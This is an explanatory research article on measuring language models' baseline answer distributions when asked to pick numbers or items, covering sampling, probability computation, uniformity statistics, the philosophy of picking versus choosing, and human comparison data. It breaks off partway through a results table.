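# Whether Language Models Hold Stable Preferences or Choose at Random When No Preference Is Stated

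## What can happen when a model picks and nothing favours any option?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is such a model trained further to answer requests. People often ask assistants to do things that have no right answer, such as naming a colour, thinking of a number, or settling a tie between two restaurants. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) lists replacing a coin flip as a common use. Models tend to repeat the same few answers rather than choose evenly among the options, and it is an open question whether this repetition reflects some kind of preference or only a habit of answering.

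Suppose a user writes "Pick a number from 1 to 10, any will do" and gets a 7, then sends the same words in a new conversation and gets 7 again. The model may choose evenly among the ten numbers, in which case the repeat is a one-in-ten coincidence. It may return 7 whenever anyone asks for a number in that range. It may return 7 to this wording and 4 to a slightly different one. Or something about 7 itself may lead the model to choose it however the question is phrased. Two identical answers fit all four explanations, and even two hundred would fit all but the first.

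### How a prompt becomes an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a piece of a word or a number. Given all the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that ends the reply. A single draw may produce the whole answer "7". The answer "17" may take one token or two, depending on the vocabulary, and if it takes two, its probability includes the product of the probabilities of both draws. Ansari points out that the product should also include the probability of stopping, because otherwise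 a model partway through writing "17" would also count as having answered "1".

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, making the most likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from 2025, for a random integer between 1 and 30. With the same prompt, its top answer had a probability of 0.36 at temperature 1.0 and 0.58 at temperature 0.7.

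Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it always takes the most probable token. It can make a model with nearly even probabilities look as if it strongly prefers one option. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.109 and each of the other nine numbers 0.099, greedy decoding produces 7 every time. The top answer can even depend on rounding error. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, the greedy answers agreed in 117 of 125 settings. Ansari attributes the eight differences to near-ties for the top answer.

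Many services also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability such as 0.95. In Ansari's data for the range 1 to 30 at temperature 1.0, this multiplied the probability of the top answer by only 1.04 in the median case. A strong skew at that temperature therefore comes mostly from the model's own probabilities.

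(The word "random" causes trouble here. A model that gives 7 with probability 0.9 is still drawing at random, in the way that a loaded die is random. People who complain that a model "isn't random" usually mean that it isn't even, or in the statistical term, that its answers do not follow a uniform distribution, in which every option has the same probability.)

Training matters as well as settings. A base model has learned only to continue text and may follow a bare question with more questions, so researchers usually give it a pattern to complete. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples, one asking for an integer between 1 and 7 with the answer 4 and another for an integer between 1 and 12 with the answer 9, followed by the real question and an "A:" for the model to continue. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests, using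 example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Base and instruction-tuned models can behave very differently. When picking a number from 1 to 30, the base version of gemma-3-4b, a small open model that Google released in 2025, gives 17 a probability of about 0.03, roughly the same as an even choice. The instruction-tuned version, with its reply already begun as "Answer: ", gives 17 a probability of 0.9996. This is an extreme case, but in all 15 base-and-tuned pairs that Ansari could compare, the tuned model's choices were less even than the base model's. These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for the largest current systems.

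The baseline distribution is how likely a model is to give each possible answer when the prompt favours none of them. The model's favourite is the most likely answer, and the term does not imply that the model likes it. A baseline distribution is specific to a model, a prompt and a temperature. It also assumes independent calls, where each request starts a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Within one conversation, a model that has just answered 7 may avoid 7 next time because it already appears in the text.

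### Requests that look alike

If a prompt says "Pick a number at random", each number should come up about equally often over many independent calls, so a model that keeps returning 7 performs the task badly. Ansari treats this as a question of calibration, using a prompt that opens "Give me a random integer".

The question "Which number do you prefer?" sets no such standard. A model that answers 7 a thousand times in a row is consistent, but its answer may not tell us anything about the model. Human writing is full of people naming their favourite colours and lucky numbers, so a model trained on it could produce a plausible favourite without having one.

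Some tasks leave a detail open. Someone who asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper has not asked the model to choose a name, but the story will probably need one. The context can make some names better than others, as when the story is set in Norway. In an extreme case, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) told 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* that they had some free time and could write about anything, in any format and style. The responses to such a prompt are informative, but an uneven spread of topics would not be a mistake.

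"Any will do" differs from all of these because it permits every answer, including the same answer every time. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone (2011) distinguishes picking from selection by a formal lottery, such as a coin toss. "Just pick one" asks for picking, while "pick at random" asks for a lottery. Ansari argues that a model with no reason to prefer any option ought to spread its probability across the options. That seems right for a prompt containing the word "random", but it is doubtful as a general rule about indifference, because the philosophical literature has a good counterexample involving soup.

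### Picking and choosing

The standard treatment of picking is "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Sunstein quotes their definition in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*: we choose when taking one alternative is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". We pick when we are indifferent between the alternatives and take one anyway. The old examples are Buridan's ass, which stands hungry between two equally good piles of hay, and al-Ghazali's hungry man with two identical dates.

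Picking covers more than identical objects. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, finds three cases in the 1977 paper. A shopper takes one can of pickles from a shelf of similar cans, and would be no better or worse off with another. A contestant faces two identical doors and stands to gain a treasure behind one of them, but has no information about which door it is. A traveller books a hotel without comparing the candidates, because the comparison isn't worth the trouble. Picking a number from 1 to 10 is like picking a can. Naming the lighthouse keeper is often more like booking the hotel, because there could be reasons to prefer some names but usually nobody bothers to look for them.

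Someone who picks repeatedly can form a regular habit without having a preference. In his review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew describes a shopper who settles on always taking the left-hand can of soup because she is indifferent between the cans and wants to stop thinking about it. An observer who recorded her purchases would see a perfectly regular pattern and might wrongly infer that she prefers that can to its neighbours. Pettigrew credits a footnote in the 1977 paper with the point that such cases refute the theory of revealed preference, on which what people regularly select shows what they prefer.

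The habit can also be sensible. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, study strategies that people settle on in advance to avoid deciding case by case, such as following a fixed rule or flipping a coin. They add that many of these strategies become so reflexive that they no longer seem to be decisions. The fixed rule shows only that a chooser with no preference can still pick the same option every time. This holds whatever produced the regularity, so a language model need not have adopted a rule in this way.

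Writers disagree about what can cause a pick without making it a choice. The social theorist Jon Elster allowed that when reasons favour no option, something like perceptual salience might determine which one a person takes. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, objects that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing. If he is right, language models never pick, because every answer has causes in the model's weights, the prompt and the random draw. Stone offers a more usable account, in which a person who picks relies on a causal process unrelated to reasons. It is still hard, though, to say which causes inside a neural network would count as reasons.

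Human number choice is an awkward case. Kubovy and Psotka, psychologists whose work Ansari discusses, argued that people who say 7 when asked for a number do so deliberately, because 7 looks spontaneous. This reason concerns the number itself, but it comes from the request. Looking spontaneous would not matter if the same people were asked how many biscuits they would like.

A preference is therefore a disposition to choose one option over another because of what the options are, and it must be stable across ways of asking. This definition applies whether or not the chooser has feelings. The shopper's choice of the left-hand can fails the first condition because it depends on where the can stands, and a choice of 7 fails the second if it depends on the word "random".

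Wang and colleagues define preference more simply, as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which also lets them leave aside whether AI systems are conscious. Taken literally, this definition would count a tendency to take the left-hand can as a preference. To exclude such tendencies, they randomise which of two options comes first and estimate the effect of position separately. That effect was large in several of their 20 models.

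### Four hypotheses

The table lists possible explanations for the user's two 7s and what each predicts when a researcher changes one thing at a time.

| Hypothesis | Same prompt, many new conversations | Reworded prompt | Listed options in a new order | "Which do you prefer?" in place of "pick at random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice | Every option about equally often | Still even | Still even, and no place in the list gains | Still even |
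| One fixed default | The same favourite most or all of the time | Same favourite | Same favourite, wherever it stands | Same favourite, about as strong |
| A default that depends on the prompt | A steady favourite for that prompt | Often a different favourite | May change, for instance if the model always takes the first option | Often a different favourite |
| A preference | A steady favourite | Same favourite | Same favourite, wherever it stands | Same favourite, and stronger than under "random" if the model can randomise when told to |

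Each hypothesis applies to a particular model and set of options, so the same model could have a fixed default for numbers and a preference among tasks. More than one can also hold at once. For example, a model might favour blue for the colour itself and also favour whichever option is listed first.

Suppose that in 100 independent calls the model answers 7 eighty times. This rules out even choice, which predicts about ten. The other three hypotheses all allow a favourite with a probability of about 0.8 on this prompt, and they predict that figure equally well. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, and the result leaves their relative odds unchanged. Ten thousand more calls would give a more precise estimate of the 0.8 but would not separate the three hypotheses, which requires evidence from a different column of the table.

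Even then, a fixed default and a preference are hard to tell apart. Their predictions differ only in the last column, and only for a model that can choose evenly among the options when asked. If it cannot, a real preference will still skew its choices when it is asked to pick at random, and will look just like a default. Rewording the prompt and reordering the options can expose a default that depends on the prompt, but telling a preference from a default that survives these changes requires other kinds of test, such as making the model carry out the option it selects.

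An even distribution is easier to over-interpret than a skewed one, because if the prompt said "at random", the model may only have been following the instruction. A person who loves blue can still choose a colour by rolling a die, and the rolls will not reveal the preference. The same applies to base models. Of all the models that Ansari measured on the range 1 to 30, the base version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, came closest to even. It gave its most likely number a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 for a perfectly even choice. But its prompt also asked for a random integer, so the result cannot show what the model would do if the word "random" were left out.

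An even split can also result from the experimenter shuffling the options. Suppose a model always picks the first of three colours, and the experimenter presents the six possible orders equally often. Each colour comes first in two of the six orders, so each receives exactly a third of the picks overall. This looks like indifference, even though the order of the list determined every answer. Tallying the picks separately for each order would reveal the effect.

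## How is a model's baseline distribution measured?

Researchers can measure a baseline distribution in two ways. They can ask the model the same question in many new conversations and count the answers, which requires only the model's replies. They can also compute the probability of each answer from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which requires more access to the model but avoids sampling error.

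### Asking repeatedly and counting

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for "a random number between 1 and X", with X set to 5, 10 or 100, and told them to return only the number. The study covered seven languages and six temperatures, with 100 independent calls for each combination, or 75,600 in total.

The researcher next extracts an answer from each reply, though some replies contain extra text. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, sometimes added a note that it could not really generate random numbers. At temperature 2.0, between 10 and 15 percent of GPT-4o-mini's replies contained nonsense after the number. After cleaning the replies, the researcher divides the count for each answer by the number of valid replies.

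The share of calls that return a given answer is an estimate of that answer's probability. If 70 of 100 calls return 7, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.046$, so the true probability of 7 probably lies between 0.61 and 0.79. That is precise enough to identify a strong favourite, but 100 calls can miss rare answers. An option with a true probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing.

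### Computing the probability of every answer

Ansari avoids sampling by going through the list of allowed answers one at a time. For each number, the program adds a possible spelling to the prompt, runs the model once, and reads off the probability of each token in that spelling given everything before it. It multiplies these together, multiplies the result by the probability that the model then stops, and adds up the results for the different spellings:

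$$P(n) = \sum_{w \in W_n} P(\text{stop} \mid c, w) \prod_{k} P(w_k \mid c, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $W_n$ is the set of token sequences that count as writing the number $n$, $w$ is one of those sequences, and $w_k$ is its $k$-th token.

The stop factor can change a score a lot. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time and begins its answer with "1" with probability 0.50. After the "1", it stops with probability 0.10, writes "7" with probability 0.60, and writes a different digit with probability 0.30. It always stops after "17". Without the stop factor, "1" scores 0.50 and "17" scores 0.30, but the 0.50 includes the 0.30 because every reply of "17" starts with "1". With the stop factor, "1" scores 0.05 (0.50 × 0.10), "17" still scores 0.30, and no reply counts towards both.

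Ansari treats an answer as finished when the model produces a line break or a special token that ends a text or a chat turn. A chat model that writes "7", starts a new line and keeps writing is therefore counted as giving a clean answer, and Ansari did not check how much difference this makes. Ansari scores each number both with and without a space in front, because in most vocabularies the two versions of "17", for example, are different tokens with very different probabilities. The method leaves out unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens, such as "1" followed by "7" in a vocabulary that has a single token for "17", so each $P(n)$ is a slight underestimate.

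The share of valid answers is the sum of $P(n)$ over all allowed numbers, which is the probability that the model writes an allowed number and then stops. Dividing each $P(n)$ by this share gives the distribution among valid answers. The share is worth reporting too. For example, the base version of Mistral-7B had the most even distribution among valid answers of any model in Ansari's study, but it gave a valid answer only 2.7% of the time. Ansari excludes cases with a share below 0.10 from the main analyses.

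The measurement takes little compute, at most 200 short runs of the model for a range of 1 to 100. The stored scores can be reused for any temperature, but the temperature has to be applied at every token. Adjusting the final probability of a two-token answer instead would give the wrong result.

### Total variation distance, entropy and chi-square

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions $p$ and $q$:

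$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This value is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It measures unevenness when $q$ is the uniform distribution, with $q_i = 1/N$ for $N$ options.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. In bits, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero when one answer is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 N$, when every option is equally likely.

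The chi-square test compares the observed counts $O_i$ with the counts $E_i$ that an even source would produce on average:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Suppose a researcher asks a model for a number from 1 to 10 in 100 calls and gets 70 sevens, 20 threes and 10 fives. If every number were equally likely, each would appear ten times on average.

| Answer | Count | Share | Difference from 0.10 | Entropy term (bits) | Chi-square term |
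|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.3602 | 360 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.4644 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.3322 | 0 |
| The other seven numbers together | 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.1568 | 440 |

TV is half of 1.40, or 0.70, so 70 of the 100 answers (60 sevens and 10 threes) would have to change to make the counts even. The largest possible TV from uniform is $1 - 1/N$, which is 0.90 for ten options, so a researcher comparing ranges of different lengths should divide by this maximum. The entropy is 1.16 bits out of a possible 3.32, the same as for an even choice among $2^{1.16} \approx 2.2$ options.

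The chi-square statistic is 440. With ten options there are nine degrees of freedom, because the tenth count follows from the other nine and the total. If all ten options were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 21.7 only one time in a hundred, so a value of 440 rules out an even distribution.

Chi-square measures how strong the evidence of unevenness is, not how uneven the answers are. The same proportions in 1,000 calls would give 4,400, while TV and entropy would stay the same. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 200 calls for each of five kinds of random pick. All five fail a test of uniformity at p < 0.001, even though their concentration differs greatly, with one letter getting 47% of the picks in its set and one number getting 97% in another.

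TV from uniform and entropy also don't show which answer a model favours. A model that always outputs 7 has the same entropy and TV from uniform as one that always outputs 3. To find out whether the favourite has changed, the researcher has to calculate TV between the two sets of answers, which is 1 in this case.

### Small samples look uneven

TV can make an even source look uneven when there are many options and few calls. Suppose we draw 100 times from a perfectly even source with 100 options, and let $X$ be the number of times one particular option appears. On average $X$ is 1, and the option's share differs from 0.01 by $|X-1|/100$. Summing over the 100 options and halving gives an expected TV of $\frac{1}{2}E|X-1|$.

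Since $X$ averages 1, its deviations above 1 and below 1 must balance. It can only fall below 1 by being 0, which is a deviation of exactly 1. The deviations below therefore contribute $P(X=0)$ to the average, the deviations above contribute the same amount, and

$$E|X-1| = 2P(X=0), \qquad E[TV] = P(X=0) = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If a source chooses evenly among 100 options, the measured total variation distance (TV) from an even distribution is about 0.37 after 100 draws, because about 37 of the options never come up. The expected TV falls to 0.12 with 1,000 draws and 0.04 with 10,000. *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (2017) derives the same general behaviour for the $L_1$ distance, which is twice TV. For even distributions with $S$ options and $n$ draws, the bias is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{S/n}$, so taking four times as many draws halves it.

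Sampling noise inflates total variation distance (TV) more when both distributions are estimated from samples. Two sets of 100 draws from the same uniform distribution over 100 options have an expected TV of about 0.52. A researcher who found that value after rewording a prompt might wrongly conclude that the new wording had changed the model's answers. Sampling also lowers measured entropy. A set of 100 draws from this distribution has an entropy of about 5.8 bits on average, while the true value is 6.64 bits.

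The remedy is to estimate how large the measure would be if there were no real difference. For a test of evenness, a researcher can simulate an even source with the same number of calls. For a comparison between two sets of answers, the researcher can shuffle them together and split them at random. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each, and used random halves to check whether answers had drifted between July and the autumn. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two periods was 0.031 bits per category, compared with 0.028 between random halves of the same answers, so there was almost no sign of drift.

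### Does the computation match real answers?

A mistake in a calculation like Ansari's, such as splitting a number into the wrong tokens, would still produce plausible figures, so Ansari compared one computed distribution with 5,000 replies that Qwen3-0.6B generated when asked for a number from 1 to 30 at temperature 0.7. The share of valid answers was 0.150 computed and 0.144 sampled. The most common answer was 15 in both cases, with a probability of 0.579 computed and 0.587 sampled. The TV distance from uniform was 0.708 computed and 0.728 sampled.

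Chance is a more likely explanation for the last gap than Ansari's, which is that TV is biased upward in small samples. That bias is large when the true probabilities are close to even, and these were far from even. Only about 720 of the 5,000 replies were valid numbers, so the sampled TV has a standard error of roughly 0.015, and a gap of 0.020 could easily arise by chance. The other two differences are also well within sampling error. The check supports the method, although it covers only one small model in one setting.

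Ansari also compared the computed probabilities on the two machines used for the greedy-decoding test, an Apple Mac Mini and a machine with an Nvidia graphics card. Over 3,715 matching settings with random draws, the median TV between the two machines' distributions was 0.017, and both distributions had the same favourite in 96.2% of cases. Near-ties again explain most of the disagreements, and they mattered most at low temperature, which turns a tiny lead into a near-certainty. Hardware therefore makes little difference in most cases, but the comparison could not reveal a mistake in the program because both machines ran the same one.

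### What breaks each method

Direct computation fails for reasoning models because they write intermediate text before they answer. With Qwen3-0.6B in its default mode, the first token is almost certain to be the marker that opens the reasoning (probability 0.99965), and the valid share is about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. Ansari closes the reasoning section in advance so that the answer comes first, but this measures the model in a mode that most users would not be using. There are far too many possible reasoning texts to add up the answer probabilities over all of them, so a practical compromise is to sample some, compute the answer probabilities at the end of each, and average them.

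Counting still works on reasoning models, but it can be slow. In Coronado-Blázquez's study, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes took several minutes to choose one number and considered up to about 40 candidates. Turning reasoning off to save time may change the result. Parikh tested 25 models that allow this, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their normal reasoning setting than with reasoning off.

Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities or their logarithms, called "logprobs". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series, although GPT-5.1 did return some. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reports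 that the service also rejected any request that set a temperature. These are users' reports, and the rules may have changed since.

A service can also accept a temperature setting but ignore it. When Parikh requested temperature 0, which should remove nearly all variation, the answers from 47 of the 105 models stayed as varied as before. For those models, counting answers measures the service's behavior at an unknown temperature.

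Introductory words before an answer affect the two methods differently. In chat mode, Qwen3-0.6B's most likely opening was "Sure", with a probability of 0.41. Someone counting replies can still find the number later in the sentence, but Ansari's computation treats the whole reply as invalid. If a model refuses, neither method has an answer to record. Leaving refusals out is reasonable as long as their share is reported, because a result of 7 in 90% of valid answers means little if the model refused four times in five.

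Spelling variants and synonyms can change which answer is the favourite. Suppose a model asked for a colour answers "blue" with probability 0.40, "grey" with 0.22 and "gray" with 0.21. Blue leads if the two spellings are counted separately, but together they total 0.43. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice tests, where "computer" and "PC" may split the probability of one idea. A follow-up, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), gives a limit on the effect. If the total probability of all the uncounted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, those strings cannot change which answer comes first, though they can still change the rest of the distribution.

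The usual solution is to list the acceptable wordings of each answer and add up their probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for "yes" and "no" in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* and point out that the result depends on the list. For counted answers, Parikh used a table of variants to merge singulars with plurals and "t-rex" with "tyrannosaurus". Whether teal and turquoise are one colour has no correct answer, so the researcher should decide before looking at the data.

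Restricting the format to avoid such trouble can change the answers. Parikh's prompts required a single word, and when asked for a painter, the models answered Picasso 59% of the time. Without the one-word rule, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh, whose usual name is longer than one word. The rule made little difference in categories with a strong favourite, such as trees.

### Many answers in one reply

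Asking for 1,000 numbers in one request costs less than making 1,000 separate requests. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested whether the two methods give the same result. They used 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15 target distributions, ranging from an even choice between 0 and 1 to the bell curve and several more complicated ones. In the batch version, they asked the model for exactly 1,000 independent samples in one response. In the independent version, they made 1,000 calls and asked for one number in each.

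They then tested whether the answers fitted the target distribution. They used the chi-square test for whole-number outcomes and, for continuous ones, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. An answer set passed if its p-value was above 0.01. In batch mode, the median model passed 7% of the distributions, and the best, GPT-4o, passed 40%. With independent requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed one, a coin with a 70% chance of giving 1.

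For the task of drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance the answers would have to move along the number line to match the target. A model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. They report typical scores of about 0.01 in batch mode and 0.15 with independent requests, but these are close to the best models' results. Scores across all models ranged from 0.009 to 0.19 in batch mode and from 0.15 to 0.51 with independent requests. GPT-4o scored 0.02 in batch mode and 0.16 with independent requests.

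The difference makes sense because a model writing a list can see its earlier answers and add those that have appeared too rarely. In an independent request it can't see them, so it tends to repeat its most common answer. On the weighted coin, six of the 11 models had error scores of 0.31 or 0.32 with independent requests, about what a model would score by answering 1 every time.

An even list is therefore not evidence of an even baseline distribution, and a model's favourites can only be measured with independent calls. Batch results also became worse beyond about 1,000 items in the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested with increasingly long lists. They also report that the error with independent calls rose gradually as they made more of them. This is odd, because no call can depend on how many others the researcher plans to make, and under their own formula the error should fall towards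 a fixed level. Noise or a change in the service seems a more likely cause than the models' ability to sample.

### What to compare an open category with

The uniform distribution is an obvious standard for judging how a model picks a number from 1 to 10, but there is no such standard for "a word" or "a colour", because nobody has a complete list of the options. An even choice would give blue 9% of the time among 11 basic colour words, but 0.1% of the time among 1,000 paint shades. A researcher can still report the share of the most common answer and the entropy without a list, but needs another standard to judge whether they are surprising.

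Word frequency is one candidate for the baseline. If a model just repeated the words it was trained on most often, its favourite in each category would be the most common word. Parikh tested this on the pooled answers of all 105 models and found that the favourite was the answer with the highest word frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories. Favourites received an average of 63% of the answers, compared with the 12% expected if models chose in proportion to word frequency. Frequency does have some influence, since more frequent words tended to receive more answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. However, it is a crude standard, because a count of the word "rose" includes the past tense of "rise" as well as the flower.

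Human answers are a more natural comparison. Psychologists have long collected category norms by asking people to list all the members of a category they can think of, such as trees. Parikh took the first item on each person's list and compared these first answers with the models' answers in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The norms reflect the people surveyed, who were American undergraduates around 2004. Of these students, 66% named the United States as a country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. Wording also affects the results. Models said diamond 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone" and 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone", the wording in the norms, so Parikh reran six categories with the original wording.

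Human norms record one answer per person, so their spread measures differences between people, each of whom might name the same tree every time. The norms therefore contain nothing comparable to 100 calls to one model, and finding that the model varies less than a crowd doesn't show that it varies less than a person. It is fairer to compare a group of models with a group of people. Parikh gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes, against 34% for the top human answer.

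The third possible standard is what other models say. Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{F + V}$$

Here $\text{count}(a)$ is how often all the other models gave answer $a$, $F$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of different answers in that category. With 104 other models answering eight times each, $F$ is 832. If there are 20 different answers, an answer the others gave 400 times scores 1.1 bits, and an answer only this model gave scores 9.7 bits. The "+1" keeps the score of a unique answer finite. The models' average scores over all categories ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4.

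Surprisal measures how unusual a model's answers are within a group of models, which is separate from how varied they are. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight calls, while the usual answer in the group was cheddar, so its surprisal for cheese is high and its observed entropy is zero. Surprisal is useful for studying preferences because a favourite that nearly every model shares is weak evidence of anything particular to one of them. A model's surprisal depends on which other models are in the group.

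The right way to test whether a favourite is stable is to compare the same model's answers to two wordings of the question, allowing for the noise in both, which requires none of the standards above.

### A protocol for measuring a baseline distribution

The following steps work for a closed model and a question such as a number from 1 to 10.

1. Write the prompt and the list of valid answers before making any calls. Choose deliberately between "any will do" and "at random", since they ask for different things. Keep to one language and report it. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1's coin flips split 54 to 46 in Chinese but were highly skewed in French and Spanish.

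2. Record the exact model version, the provider, the date, any system prompt, and the settings for temperature, truncation and reasoning. If the service accepts a temperature, make 20 calls at 0 and 20 at 1. If the answers vary just as much at 0, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

3. Write the rules for reading replies: which spellings and synonyms to merge, what to do with extra text, and what counts as a refusal. Try them on the 40 trial replies, then leave them alone.

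4. Make at least 200 calls for ten options or 1,000 for a hundred, each in a new conversation. The chi-square test needs an expected count of about five per option, so both are more than enough for it. When comparing two prompts, alternate between them so that a change in the service affects both. If the prompt lists the options, shuffle the list for every call and save the order, because many models favour a particular position.

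5. Report the share of valid answers, the full table of counts, and the favourite's share with its standard error. Add the entropy, and for a closed list also TV from uniform and chi-square.

6. Simulate an even source with the same number of valid answers and compare its TV with the observed one. The code below does this for ten options and 200 answers, where the average should be about 0.08. An observed TV above the second number that it prints would occur by chance about once in a hundred times.

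```
import numpy as np

k, n = 10, 200   # number of options, number of valid answers
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
counts = rng.multinomial(n, [1/k] * k, size=10000)
tv = 0.5 * np.abs(counts / n - 1/k).sum(axis=1)
print(tv.mean(), np.quantile(tv, 0.99))
```

7. For an open category, skip the comparison with uniform and put the same prompt to several other models, or use the exact wording of a published set of human norms.

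8. If the model's weights are public, compute the answer probabilities as well, and check them against sampled replies in at least one setting for each model. Ansari recommends this check for every model, having made it for only one.

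## Which numbers do models pick?

When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, most models answer 7. People also pick 7 more often than any other digit, so a common explanation is that models learned the habit from human writing. One matching number is weak evidence for this explanation, but psychologists have learned enough about how people pick numbers to allow a more detailed comparison.

### How people pick a number

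Kubovy and Psotka (1976), in *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, asked 558 passersby for "the first number that comes to mind between 0 and 9". When they pooled the answers with three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7, nearly three times an even share. They then varied the question. Of 166 people asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% said 27, but of 139 people asked for a number in the seventies, only 15.5% said 77. The Ruffian, a newsletter by Ian Leslie, describes two more variations in which about 17% of people chose 7. In one, the range was 6 to 15. In the other, the range was 0 to 9 and the experimenter casually added "Like 7".

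If people chose 7 because it is lucky or because it appears in the Bible, these changes should make little difference. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. They conjectured that 7 seems spontaneous because 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is the traditional midpoint, and the other digits belong to the familiar groups 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 6, 9. In the range 6 to 15, 17% still chose 7, compared with the 10% expected from an even choice among ten numbers, so Leslie goes too far in writing that the preference for 7 disappears in that range.

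Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011), in *A short note on number preference*, describe a mathematical version of this idea, which they credit to Griffiths and Tenenbaum. People asked for a random digit give the one that would best convince a listener that the choice was random. If $x$ is the digit and the alternative to a random draw is some simple rule, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{random} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{random})\,P(\text{random})}{P(x \mid \text{random})\,P(\text{random}) + P(x \mid \text{rule})\,P(\text{rule})}$$

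A random draw produces every digit with probability 0.1, so the digit that looks most random is the one that simple rules are least likely to produce. Suppose random draws and rules are equally common, and rules produce 8 with probability 0.15 (it is even and a power of 2) but 7 with probability 0.02. Then the probability that the digit was drawn at random is 0.1/0.25 = 0.40 for an 8 and 0.1/0.12 = 0.83 for a 7. In this probability model, 7 is the only digit with none of the properties that suggest a rule.

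Number preferences also vary by culture. Gauvrit and Delahaye cite studies in which 9 was more popular than 7 in Nigeria and 3 was the favourite in Turkey. But people may like one number and give another as random. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group for a random number from 1 to 100 and another for their favourite. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.48, so they overlapped only partly. The random numbers averaged 46.9 and the favourites 30.7. People liked 7 and 13, but 5, 67 and 69 tied as the most common random answers. So even in people, a random pick is an unreliable guide to preference.

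### The favourites at each range

Coronado-Blázquez tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier: DeepSeek-R1 (a 14-billion-parameter version), Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4. The most popular answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in about 80% of all calls for 1 to 10, across languages and temperatures.

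The models picked few of the available numbers. Phi-4, prompted in Spanish for a number from 1 to 5, gave only 3 and 4 at every temperature. GPT-4o-mini, prompted in English for a number from 1 to 100 at temperature 0.8, produced eight different numbers in 100 calls. Another run with 1,000 calls added only two more.

Ansari's study covers smaller open models but measures their probabilities directly. The table shows the most common favourite for each range and the number of conditions in which it came first. A condition is one model with one prompt format. The 33 tuned conditions cover fewer than 33 models because most tuned models count twice, once with an ordinary chat prompt and once with the reply already begun as "Answer: ".

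| Range | Leading favourite, tuned models | Conditions | Leading favourite, base models | Conditions |
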